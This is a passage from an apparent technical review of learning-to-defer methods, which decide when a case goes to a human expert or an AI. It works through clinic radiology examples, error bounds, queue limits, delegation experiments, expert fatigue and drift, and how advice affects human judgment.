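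They also tested the method on images, tweets and chest X-rays, with almost entirely simulated experts. In one test, the "expert" labelled the first few of ten image categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. Joint training beat the plug-in rule by about 1 percentage point on average, and by nearly 8 points with only 2,000 training images. A more realistic test drew the expert's answers from real crowdworkers' labels, which were right about 95% of the time. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy there, against 95.1% for the plug-in rule. On tweets, with an expert who did worse on some dialects, the two methods were about half a point apart, and the difference could have been due to chance. Joint training seems to help most when data are scarce or the classifier is too simple for the task. None of these tests had a person answering the deferred cases as they arose.

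Joint training can produce impossible estimates of human accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect the human model. In the example, the radiologist's accuracy can be recovered as *p*(defer)/(1 − *p*(defer)) = 0.47/0.53, or about 0.9. But a trained network can also give "defer" a share of 0.6, and the formula then gives an accuracy of 150%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found estimates above 100% for 39.4% of the test images in a simulation. Even after they capped these at 100%, the estimates differed from the simulated expert's real accuracy by 7.6 points on average. Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no output for whether the person will be right, and it reduced the average gap to 3.0 points. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning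 to Defer*, trace the problem to the symmetry of the loss and offer an asymmetric version that gives valid probabilities.

An impossible estimate can still lead to the right allocation, because the allocation depends only on which share is largest. But a clinic that later wants to account for the radiologist's time, or to treat missed disease as worse than a false alarm, needs the actual number.

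### What a wrong prediction costs

With a plug-in rule, we can calculate exactly how much loss a wrong human model causes. For one case, let *q* be the person's true accuracy, *q̂* the predicted accuracy and *a* the AI's accuracy. The system defers to the person when *q̂* ≥ *a*, but it should defer when *q* ≥ *a*. It can therefore choose wrongly only if *a* lies between *q* and *q̂*. If *q* and *q̂* are both above *a* or both below it, the case goes to whichever of the person and the AI is more accurate.

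When *a* does lie between them, the case goes to the worse decision-maker, and the chance of a correct answer falls by |*q* − *a*|. Since *a* is somewhere on the line from *q* to *q̂*, this loss can't be larger than the whole distance |*q̂* − *q*|. Averaging over all cases gives

accuracy lost ≤ average of |*q̂* − *q*|

So if the model's predictions of a person's accuracy are off by 5 percentage points on average, the system is at most 5 points less accurate than it would be with perfect knowledge of that person. This partly answers Hong and Bhatia's worry that small errors can have catastrophic results, at least for allocating single cases.

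The actual loss depends on which side of the AI's accuracy the error falls:

| AI's accuracy *a* | Predicted *q̂* | True *q* | Error in prediction | Case goes to | Accuracy lost on the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 13 points | person (wrongly) | 8 points |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 10 points | person (rightly) | none |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 6 points | AI (wrongly) | 5 points |

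If 30% of a clinic's films are like those in the top row and it allocates the rest correctly, its overall accuracy falls by 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 points. Out of 1,000 films, 300 are of this kind, and the radiologist reads 216 of them correctly, while the AI would have read 240 correctly. In the middle row, the model's estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is far too high, but the clinic loses nothing because she is still the better reader. The error in the bottom row is the smallest in the table, but it still lowers accuracy on those films by 5 points. A designer choosing between two human models should therefore compare the allocations they produce, since the model with the smaller average error may assign more cases to the less accurate reader.

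The bound also becomes much tighter when the person and the AI are rarely close in accuracy. If the prediction is never off by more than *ε*, only cases in which the two are within *ε* of each other can go to the wrong one, and each of those loses at most *ε*. The total loss is therefore at most *ε* times the share of such cases. If the gaps between person and AI are spread evenly from 0 to 50 points, an error of 10 points puts 20% of cases at risk, for a total loss of at most 2 points. An error of 5 points puts 10% at risk, for a loss of at most half a point. Halving the error here cuts the maximum loss to a quarter, because it halves both the share of cases at risk and the most that each can lose.

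A misspecified model can do more damage, because its errors are large and don't shrink. The radiologist in the earlier example is right on 95% of adults and 65% of children, but a misspecified model might predict 80% accuracy for both. If the AI is right on 85% of both groups, every film goes to the AI. That is correct for the children, but it lowers accuracy by 10 points on the adults, or 5 points overall. If the AI is right on 75% of both groups, every film goes to her, which lowers accuracy by 10 points on the children.

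*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves a related bound for rules that pass cases from one AI model to another. The bound on the extra loss depends on the error in the score that decides which cases to pass on. The paper splits the squared error into two parts. One comes from misspecifying the form of the scoring model, and the other comes from having too little data and shrinks as the number of validation cases grows.

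The derivation above takes *a* as known. If the system instead uses an estimate *â* of the AI's accuracy, the loss on a case is at most |*q̂* − *q*| + |*â* − *a*|, so the two errors add up in the worst case. *q* must also be the person's accuracy when she is working in the system, where she may see the AI's view or be tired. For this reason, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces *q* with a quantity that changes over time.

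The bound also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with joint training, where the human model affects what the AI learns as well as who gets the case. Suppose the clinic trains its AI to concentrate on children because it believes the radiologist reads 95% of adults' films correctly, but her true figure is 72%. If the clinic had a general-purpose AI that read 80% of adults' films correctly, it could fix the mistake by giving those films to the AI. The specialised AI reads only 60% of them correctly, so the radiologist is still the better choice, and the clinic has to train a new AI to recover the loss.

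### When some mistakes are worse than others

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose two readers each see 1,000 films, of which 100 show disease. Reader A misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms, while reader B misses 50 and raises 50. Both are 90% accurate, but if a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does ten, reader A's errors do 10 × 10 + 90 = 190 units of harm and reader B's do 10 × 50 + 50 = 550.

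An AI with 60 misses and 20 false alarms would be 92% accurate, so a rule based on accuracy would select it over both readers. But its errors would cost 620, more than either reader's.

Mozannar and Sontag's general loss allows for this by giving each kind of mistake its own cost. The rule then becomes to defer when the person's expected cost is no higher than the AI's. (Their surrogate has a general version too, which weights each possible answer by how much cheaper it is than the most expensive one.) Suppose a calibrated AI rates a film at 5% for disease. Its answer is "no disease", which is right 95% of the time, while reader A misses 10% of diseased films and raises an alarm on 10% of healthy ones. On accuracy, the film should go to the AI. The expected costs are:

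- AI: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5
- reader A: 0.05 × 0.10 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

Based on cost, the film should go to reader A. This assumes that she does as well on films the AI rates low as she does on others, although disease the AI can barely detect may be hard for her to detect too. But she would have to miss 81% of the disease in such films before the AI became the lower-cost choice, so even a very rough estimate of her miss rate is enough here.

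The same argument about misallocation applies when costs replace accuracies. A case is assigned wrongly only if the AI's expected cost lies between the person's true and predicted costs. But the model of the person now has to predict misses and false alarms separately, and errors in predicting misses matter more than errors in predicting false alarms.

Total accuracy can also hide who suffers from the mistakes. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on tweets, the classifier's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tweets it flagged as offensive, was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The simulated human moderator had a gap of only 0.03. When a plug-in rule divided the tweets between them, the whole system's gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's. With a different simulated moderator, who made more mistakes on tweets that were not in African-American English,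 the system's gap fell to 0.151. Adding a fair moderator therefore does not guarantee a fair result, because the system's false-alarm rate depends on which tweets the classifier and the moderator each judge.

### When human time is limited

Most films in the clinic look healthy to the AI, and the cost rule would send a great many of them to the radiologist, even though the AI was meant to save her time. To limit deferrals, Mozannar and Sontag add a penalty *c* to each one, so the AI defers only when *q* − *c* ≥ *a*. With *c* = 0.05, the radiologist gets a film only if she is at least 5 percentage points more accurate on it than the AI.

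A fixed charge suits people who are paid by the task and always available. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that it is wrong for a hospital department or a fraud team, where the number of experts is fixed. There, the main drawback of sending one more case is that every later case waits longer. They call this the shadow price of capacity, and it rises with the length of the queue. In their mathematical model, the best rule sends fewer cases to people when the backlog grows, and more when the AI becomes less reliable. If cases arrive too fast and the AI is too unreliable, no rule can both maintain the safety standard and keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

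Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, work out a similar rule for social media, where the shortage of reviewers is extreme. They cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms typically compute each post's expected harm, remove posts above one threshold, keep those below a lower one, and send the rest for review.

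Lykouris and Weng point out that expected harm is a poor measure of how much a review would help. Suppose one type of post has a harm of +1 or −1 with equal probability, where a negative number means that the post is worth keeping. The average is zero, and the AI loses 0.5 on average whether it keeps or removes such posts. Another type has a harm of −2 nine times out of ten and +10 the rest of the time. The average is −0.8, so the AI keeps these posts and loses 1.0 on average from the few that are very harmful. Reviewing the second type prevents twice as much loss, even though the first looks like the better candidate because its average is exactly on the borderline between keeping and removing.

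Their rule multiplies this preventable loss by how long people will see the post, weights the result, and compares it with the number of similar posts already waiting. Posts with a small preventable loss therefore get a review only when the queue is short. In their simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue.

Both models make the strong assumption that human reviewers are always right, which in the notation above means *q* = 1 for every case. Lykouris and Weng's reviewers always discover the true harm of a post, and in Wang and Rachev's model a review takes labour and causes delay but never ends in a mistake. This assumption keeps the mathematics of queues manageable, but it leaves out the question of whether the reviewer would do better than the AI.

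Queues also affect what the system can learn, because the platform learns the correct label only for posts that somebody reviewed, and only after a delay in the queue. Lykouris and Weng therefore send some posts for review mainly because the labels will improve later decisions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses a version of the problem in which a language model passes questions to busy experts, whose delayed answers are the only evidence of the model's accuracy.

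A shortage of time also changes which errors in the human model do harm. If the radiologist can read only 20 of 100 films, the clinic should give her the 20 with the largest gain, *q* − *a*. A model that overrates her by 10 points on every film then does no harm, because the order of the films stays the same. Without the limit, the same error would send her films that the AI reads better. Errors that differ between films can still do harm by changing the order. Suppose she has time for one more film, and she would beat the AI by 15 points on one waiting film and by 5 on another. If the model overrates her by 12 points on the second film only, it predicts a gain of 17 there, so the clinic gives her that film and gains 5 points instead of 15.

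Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, applied this kind of allocation to data from real people. Workers on Mechanical Turk had sorted 100 images into categories, 146 of them alone and 160 with the AI's recommendation. The human model was a set of straight lines. If *l* is the AI's estimated probability of being right about an image, the lines in Fügener, Walzner and Gupta's appendix predict these accuracies for one person:

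- alone: 0.44 + 0.31*l*
- with AI advice: 0.24 + 0.74*l*

When human time is free and each image gets at most one person, comparing the two lines with *l* gives the best allocation. Below *l* = 0.47, a person does best alone, because the advice is wrong too often. From 0.47 to 0.92, a person with advice does best. Above 0.92, the AI does best alone.

When human time is limited, it is better to automate more images and assign people to the hard ones, with several people working on the same image. With enough human time for one reading per image, the best allocation gave the 64 easiest images to the AI, the next 16 to one person with advice, and each of the 20 hardest to a group of four or five people without advice. In simulations that drew on the workers' recorded answers, the method gained 19.5 points over one unaided person per image. Giving everything to the AI gained 8.9 points, and giving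 everyone advice gained 11.7. The advantage depends partly on having groups of people whose answers can correct each other, which a clinic with two radiologists doesn't have.

### Letting people choose what to hand over

All of these systems need a model of human accuracy because the machine decides who gets each case. The alternative is to let people decide which cases to keep. Someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong could hand over those cases, and the system would not need to predict her accuracy.

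Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. They recruited 449 people on Mechanical Turk and asked each to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten categories each time. The AI, an image classifier from Google, got 77 right. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer, whether it came from them or the AI. One group worked alone. Another could delegate images to the AI, knowing its overall accuracy but never seeing its answers.

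To test delegation by the AI, a third group classified all 100 images without AI, and the researchers combined the group's answers with the AI's afterwards. They used the person's answer if the AI's score for its best answer was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the AI's answer otherwise.

| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
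| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |

Letting people delegate produced no statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.12), and they would have done better by delegating every image to the AI. When the AI delegated, only 3 of the 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone. With perfect allocation, which counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right, accuracy would have been 89.9%.

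The AI's rule is a plug-in rule with about the crudest human model available. It assumes that everyone is 71.7% accurate on every image, but people who worked alone scored from 31% to 100%. The rule still worked because the images it assigned wrongly were mostly ones where the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right. According to the line that Fügener, Walzner and Gupta fitted to a later group of workers, a person gets about 53% right on images where the AI's chance is 30%. That is far below 71.7% but well above 30%, so the rule is still correct to give those images to a person. On the same line, the threshold should have been 0.64. Using 0.717 misassigns only the images where the AI's chance falls between the two thresholds, and lowers the chance of a correct answer on each by at most 5 or 6 points. Fügener and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.65 to 0.81 and always got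 more than 84% accuracy.

The people who delegated had the equivalent information from their side, namely their own sense of certainty and one average figure for the AI's performance. They delegated few images, and among the harder ones (those that fewer than 70% of people got right), the chance of delegating was unrelated to how hard the image was.

To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment with 453 people, who also rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers gave some participants no further guidance, advised others to delegate any image they rated below 4, and had the system delegate those images automatically for the rest.

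| Condition | Images delegated | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People followed the rule once they knew it, which suggests they weren't simply reluctant to use the AI. But even when the rule was enforced, they did not do statistically significantly better than the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people don't know what they know. Among the easier images, people were more certain about those that were in fact easier, but among the hard ones, their average certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty.

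People's certainty did track their accuracy, however. Without guidance, the answers they kept were right 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the time at the four levels of certainty, from lowest to highest. The rule therefore seems sensible on average, since only the top level beats the AI's 77%. It may have gained so little partly because an image that confuses a person can also confuse the AI, and people had no information about that. When the rule was enforced, they also reported more certainty than the difficulty of the images justified, perhaps to stop the system from taking images away.

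Feedback didn't help in a third experiment, with 289 people. Half of them saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. They delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% for those without feedback, and the two groups were about equally accurate. A fourth experiment used blurrier photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. People alone got 48.1% right, and those who could delegate got 51.2%. Letting the AI delegate still reached about 63% with a threshold of 0.50, which is close to the average human accuracy. It beat both people alone and the AI alone at every reported threshold below 0.95.

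These results support letting the AI allocate the cases, at least when laypeople are sorting photographs. Radiologists may have a better sense of their own limits, though Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training hardly improved this ability. The 87% also comes from people who classified every image and didn't know that an AI would use only some of their answers. In a working system, people would see mainly the images that were difficult for the AI, and might take more care over them or tire sooner.

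## When the person changes: new people, fatigue and drift

A model fitted to a radiologist's past readings can go out of date when a colleague takes over the shift or when the same radiologist gets better or worse during the day. The deferral rule stays the same in both cases, but it depends on the current accuracy of whoever is on duty, which the system's records may not reflect.

### Learning from a newcomer's first answers

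The simplest way to handle a new radiologist is to treat her as an average one. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) use a small simulation to show how this fails. They generated three clusters of points. Two contained one class each, and the third was an even mixture of both, so no classifier could be right more than half the time there. Three simulated experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. Their average is 59%, so a perfect rule for the average expert would send the whole mixed cluster to whoever is available. Compared with the classifier, this raises accuracy on those cases by 45 percentage points with the best expert and lowers it by 49 with the worst. The system they trained on the average expert used the same boundary for everyone, which gave the worst expert too many cases and the best too few.

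The clinic could instead train a separate system for each new radiologist, but that takes many examples of her work. Tailor and colleagues train one system on many experts so that it learns how they tend to differ, then adjust it to the newcomer using a few of her answers.

The newcomer first reads a small number of old films with known diagnoses, perhaps as a warm-up before her shift. Each one yields a film, the true diagnosis and her answer. Together they form her context set. A neural network called an encoder turns each of these examples into a list of numbers, and the system averages the lists into a single summary of her, *ψ*. The scores for "disease" and "healthy" depend only on the current film, *x*, while the score for "defer" depends on both *x* and *ψ*. The best rule is to defer when

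P(*m* = *y* | *x*, *e*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

where *e* stands for this particular expert. To train the system, Tailor and colleagues add up Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss over all the training experts, each with a context set of their own. The same film can then go to one radiologist and stay with the AI when another is on duty.

Averaging gives every example in the context set equal weight, which can hide a useful strength. A radiologist who is mediocre overall may be excellent at spotting broken ribs. A second version of the encoder gives more weight to examples that resemble the current film, so when the system is deciding about a rib, it relies mainly on her record with ribs.

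The other approach is fine-tuning. The system starts as a model of the average expert, and when a new expert arrives, it trains for a few more steps on her context set. This needs no encoder, but the extra training takes time whenever the expert changes. In one comparison, the fine-tuned system took 248 seconds to process 5,000 images and the encoder took 15. During training, though, each pass through the data took nearly four times as long with the encoder.

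Tailor and colleagues tested both approaches with simulated experts on everyday photographs, German traffic signs and skin lesions. Each expert always classified one category of image correctly (five for traffic signs). On the other categories, they were right with probability *p* and otherwise guessed. At *p* = 0.1 the experts were specialists with little in common, and at *p* = 0.95 they were nearly identical. Ten experts took part in training, and the researchers replaced five of them with new ones for the test.

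When the experts differed widely from one another, both approaches chose better cases to defer than the average-expert system did, and the encoder did best. The advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. When the number of deferrals was limited, the encoder reliably matched or beat the average-expert system on traffic signs and skin lesions only if the experts were most diverse. Among Agarwal and colleagues' real fact-checkers, tailoring the system to individuals added little.

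### A newcomer unlike the others

Context sets are too small to measure a person's accuracy on each kind of case. In the photograph test, 50 examples covered 10 categories, about five each. In the traffic-sign test, 50 examples covered 43 types of sign, about one each. One answer about a stop sign is very weak evidence of how well someone recognises stop signs, so the system has to fill the gaps with what it learned from earlier experts.

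This is reasonable if the newcomer resembles the training experts. Tailor and colleagues' theory assumes that she comes from the same population, and they create the new experts in their tests the same way as the training experts. To explain why such a system would be useful, they mention radiologists from a neighbouring hospital and a radiologist whose abilities decline through illness, but they never test it on anyone from outside the population.

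A simple calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the clinic's earlier radiologists all read about 85% of films correctly, and the system gives this history the same weight as 40 of the newcomer's own readings. She reads 20 warm-up films and gets 12 right, or 60%. The estimate of her accuracy is then

(0.85 × 40 + 12) / (40 + 20) = 77%

If she is a typical radiologist who had a bad morning, 77% is a better guess than 60%. But if her true accuracy is 60%, the estimate is 17 points too high. If the AI reads 70% of films correctly, the clinic will send her films that the AI should have read, and accuracy on those films will be 10 percentage points lower. After 200 films at the same success rate, her estimate falls to 64% and the clinic sends the films to the AI. The encoder doesn't use a formula like this one, but training it on a narrow population can have the same effect.

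Having no context set at all was less of a problem, at least for the encoder. Without one, it left nearly 99% of images to the classifier in a test on photographs. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, since the system has no information about the expert. But it is safe only if the classifier is good, and a skilled newcomer goes mostly unused until somebody collects her answers.

Later work has looked at other weaknesses of the method. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) considers a hospital that has only a few past answers from each of its existing experts, so that even the training data are scarce. It too conditions a single model on a small context set, because separate models for every expert would take a lot of resources and couldn't share what they learn. A context set collected in the morning also doesn't show how a radiologist performs once she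 is tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, tested Tailor and colleagues' method on simulated experts who tire as they work. On images of colon tissue and mouse bone, which have only three or four categories, it did only slightly better than systems that don't distinguish between experts.

### How much people change during a shift

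Radiologists seem to read differently at different hours. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and others, in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. For 1,000 healthy women, that means about 173 false alarms in the early morning and 283 in the late morning. The readers may have become worse at telling healthy tissue from cancer, or they may have become readier to report disease, which raises false alarms but also reduces missed cancers. Anyone designing an allocation rule that weights misses and false alarms differently would need to know which had happened.

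Mou and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Vosshenrich and others that compared residents' drafts of 117,402 radiology reports with the final versions that senior staff had checked. The drafts resembled the final versions less and less over the day, with a partial recovery after lunch that was weaker towards the end of the week. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of editing is only a rough guide to diagnostic errors.

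Large declines may be fairly rare, though. Mou and colleagues examined the records of 2,571 crowdworkers who had each labelled 200 photographs. Only 18 of them, or 0.7%, were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Nine of the 18 had failed attention checks.

### A deferral rule that depends on the time

Mou and colleagues keep the deferral rule but let the person's accuracy depend on the time, *t*. Her accuracy becomes P<sub>*t*</sub>(*m*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y* | *x*), where *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is her answer at that time. The AI's side of the comparison doesn't change over the day, because the AI doesn't tire and the method assumes that the cases stay the same.

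Tracking the time of day helps only if the radiologist is better than the AI at some hours and worse at others. Suppose the AI reads 80% of films correctly, while she reads 90% correctly in the morning and 74% in the afternoon, with equal numbers of films in each. Her average is 82%, so a rule based on average accuracy sends her every film and gets 82% right. Switching to the AI after lunch raises that to 85%.

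Mou and colleagues built two versions of this rule. The simpler one has a separate "defer" output for each position in a session, so the standard for deferring can differ between the tenth film and the fortieth. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from each film to the next. For each film, it updates the summary with the image and whether the expert's last known answer was right, then computes the "defer" score from the summary. During training, the network gets the expert's result after every film, but in use it gets results only for films it has deferred, so it reuses the most recent result between deferrals.

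For the main test, the researchers turned the records of three of the 18 declining crowdworkers into curves of accuracy over a session. From each curve, they simulated an expert whose chance of being right depended only on the position in the session. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for the first 120 of 200 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy for a while and then recovered, and annotator 54 declined in the second half before partly recovering. The middle three columns below give the accuracy of the human-AI system with each simulated expert. The last column gives the recurrent version's gain when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers.

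| Annotator | Ignoring time | Recurrent | Recurrent, no feedback | Gain on real answers, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.70% | 93.34% | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.66% | 93.62% | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.84% | 94.80% | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

The largest gain comes from annotator 454, who passed only 6 of 10 attention checks, so it may reflect carelessness more than fatigue. The other two, who passed 9 and 8, are more like conscientious professionals, but the gain for annotator 54's real answers could be due to chance.

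Feedback on the expert's answers helped little. The network had mostly learned when each expert tends to perform well, and the simpler version, which gets no feedback, did about as well. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. When annotator 454's simulated accuracy fell 15 points below its usual level for five images, feedback added 0.58 points, compared with 0.37 on the same images without the drop.

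The replay of real answers shows that the method can handle real mistakes, which cluster on difficult images. But the researchers derived each annotator's curve from the same 200 answers they replayed, so the timetable was bound to fit. The test can't show that a person's decline in one session predicts their decline in the next, which a clinic would need to know.

A system can do harm if it wrongly predicts how a person's accuracy will change during a session. In another simulation, Mou and colleagues ran the session for ten images longer than in training. When annotator 54 was 10 points less accurate than expected on those extra images, the recurrent version did 1.58 points worse than the system that ignored time. The simpler version, which kept using its last "defer" output, still did slightly better than the system that ignored time.

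In their chest X-ray test, which is closer to clinical practice, the recurrent version raised the average AUROC over 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836. AUROC is the probability that the system gives a film with a certain finding a higher score than a film without it. Random guessing would get 0.5.

But the radiologist in this test was also simulated, and her accuracy varied much more than the evidence supports. Mou and colleagues took the weekly rhythm from the study of residents' reports and fitted it to the range of accuracies of three real radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%. They found that drift on that scale was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they enlarged the swings within each day sixfold and those between days twofold, capping the result so that her accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of real performance. By their own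 account, then, a hospital with ordinary radiologists might gain almost nothing from this method, unless its AI is so close to them in accuracy that small swings decide who is better.

### Saving a person's best hours

Mou and colleagues' simulated experts change over time, whether or not the system gives them any work. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that people tire only from the cases delegated to them. In their model, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve as the cases add up, and doesn't recover until the next session. In one of their tests, the simulated people started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100%, and eventually fell to between 40% and 50%.

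Under this assumption, comparing the two accuracies case by case is no longer the best rule, because every film a radiologist reads now makes her worse at later ones. Suppose she reads 95% correctly on her first ten films and 75% after that. Ten easy films arrive first, then ten hard ones. The AI reads 90% of the easy films correctly and 60% of the hard ones. The case-by-case rule gives her all twenty, because she is better than the AI on each one when it arrives, and the clinic can expect 9.5 + 7.5 = 17 correct readings. If the AI takes the easy films and she reads the hard ones while fresh, the clinic can expect 9 + 9.5 = 18.5.

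Zhang and colleagues find such plans by letting the system see how many cases the person has already handled. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out many sequences of decisions and learns from their total reward. They also set upper and lower limits on the amount of human work. In their tests, this method beat those that treat people as constant, on all four sets of images and at every level of delegation. However, the simulated people followed the same family of curves in training and in testing, so the results show what a system can gain if fatigue works this way. A person who recovers during a coffee break, or who gets bored when there is too little to do, would not fit the model.

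### Noticing that someone has recovered

A system gets feedback about a person's accuracy only from the cases it gives her, so overestimates are much easier to correct than underestimates. If a clinic's system overrates a radiologist, it gives her too many films, and her mistakes soon bring the estimate down. If the system underrates her, it may stop giving her films, and then it gets no evidence that the estimate is too low.

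Suppose the AI reads 80% of films correctly and the radiologist's accuracy drops to 75% before lunch. The system detects the drop and gives every film to the AI. After a break she is back at 90%, but because she is no longer reading films, the system's estimate of her accuracy stays at 75%. The clinic's accuracy is then 10 percentage points lower than it would be if she read the films. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers to the person can't detect a recovery. A learned timetable can help if she always recovers after lunch, but not if she was distracted for an hour.

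They suggest that the system could occasionally defer just to collect feedback. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, work out how much this kind of exploration hurts performance when a system learns only from feedback on its own decisions. For each case, their system chooses one of the possible answers or one of the available experts, and it finds out only whether that choice was right. It takes the option it currently rates highest with probability 1 − *γ* and picks any option at random with probability *γ*.

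The system rarely gets results from unlikely choices, so it gives those results extra weight. If it had a 5% chance of consulting an expert and did, the result counts 20 times. This makes the estimates correct on average but noisy, because one lucky answer can shift them a lot.

In the main theorem, *γ* is 1/*t*<sup>1/3</sup> for the *t*-th case, capped at one half, so the system has a 10% chance of exploring on the thousandth case and a 1% chance on the millionth. It makes roughly 150 random choices in the first thousand cases and 15,000 in the first million. Dang and colleagues measure regret, the system's extra loss compared with the best single rule chosen in hindsight. They prove that after *T* cases the expected regret is at most proportional to *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, under fairly strong assumptions about the form of the model. The limit on average regret per case shrinks in proportion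 to 1/*T*<sup>1/3</sup>, so it halves whenever the number of cases grows eightfold.

Dang and colleagues also tested a variant of the system on 100,000 news stories, with three simulated experts who came and went and whose specialities shifted between topics. The variant made about 6,100 random choices. The experts were usually right about the stories it gave them, even as their specialities changed.

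A clinic couldn't use this scheme unchanged, because some of the random choices would be random diagnoses. The clinic could explore only by giving the radiologist films that it would otherwise leave to the AI. The scheme also explores less and less over time, which makes it a poor fit for someone who may tire and recover every day. The theorem compares the system with the best fixed rule, which can't adjust to a recovery either unless its inputs, such as the time of day, reveal it.

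Exploring at a constant rate lowers accuracy only slightly, but it can be slow to detect a recovery. If the radiologist is still at 75% and the clinic sends her one film in 20, overall accuracy falls by 5/20 = 0.25 points. If she has recovered to 90%, the clinic has to learn this from her results. She would get about 27 of 30 exploratory films right, compared with 22 or 23 if she hadn't recovered, and with many fewer than 30 the difference could easily be luck. At one film in 20, collecting 30 readings takes 600 films, by which time her shift may be over. Sending her one film in four would reduce that to 120 films, but would lower overall accuracy by 1.25 points while she is still at 75%.

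The calculation also assumes that the clinic learns at once whether each reading was right. In Mou and colleagues' simulation of annotator 454, feedback added 0.36 points when it arrived immediately and 0.15 when it arrived only every ten images. The gain fell less, to 0.27, when 30% of the results were wrong. It can take months to learn whether a radiologist's reading was right, so ordinary cases are almost useless for tracking how she changes during a day.

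The clinic could avoid the delay by repeating the warm-up from Tailor and colleagues' method in the middle of a shift, using films with known diagnoses, with no risk to patients. This would take some of her time, and a short set would still leave a lot of uncertainty, but she could read 30 known films in a row without waiting for 600 others to pass through the system.

It would also give her employer an hour-by-hour record of her mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that hospitals or platforms could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using them only for the deferral decision. They also want experts to be able to override the system, because it takes cases away from people it rates as unreliable, and a wrong rating reduces human oversight. An override would let a rested radiologist ask for her films back, but only if she can tell that she has recovered.

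## When the person responds to the system

The system a radiologist works in can also change her accuracy. The AI's advice may mislead her, or she may look less carefully because the AI has already checked the film. Hiding the AI's assessment doesn't fully solve the problem, because she can still infer something about a film from the fact that it reached her.

### Accurate advice that didn't help

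The low weight on AI advice reported earlier comes from a radiology experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The researchers varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information (facts about the case that the AI doesn't have). In the interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), Moehring says that more than 225 radiologists took part and that the AI was trained on roughly 250,000 X-rays. By itself, the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists.

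Most of the radiologists could therefore have improved by copying the AI. They moved their assessments towards its predictions, but on average their accuracy didn't change. Contextual information did make them more accurate.

Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that a film showed no disease, but less accurate when it was uncertain. A clinic that knew only the average effect would conclude that advice makes no difference, when it would do better to show confident assessments and hide uncertain ones. But the films on which the AI is confident are also the ones it can most safely read alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using advice can be corrected, the best design gives each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both.

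The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's advice. They also wrongly treated its predictions as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same film.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating shared evidence as independent is the correlation neglect described earlier. Suppose half of the films show disease, and the radiologist and the AI both notice the same shadow, which raises the log-odds of disease by 1. Her estimate of the probability of disease should stay at 73%, but if she counts the shadow twice, it rises to 88%.

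This makes her overconfident without changing her verdict, but her verdict can change when she has information the AI lacks. Suppose she also remembers an old scar that probably explains the shadow, worth −1.5. On her own she gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, or 38%, and reports no disease. The AI, which uses only the shadow, puts the chance of disease at 73%. The right answer is still 38%, but if she adds the AI's 1 to her −0.5, she gets 0.5, or 62%, and reports disease.

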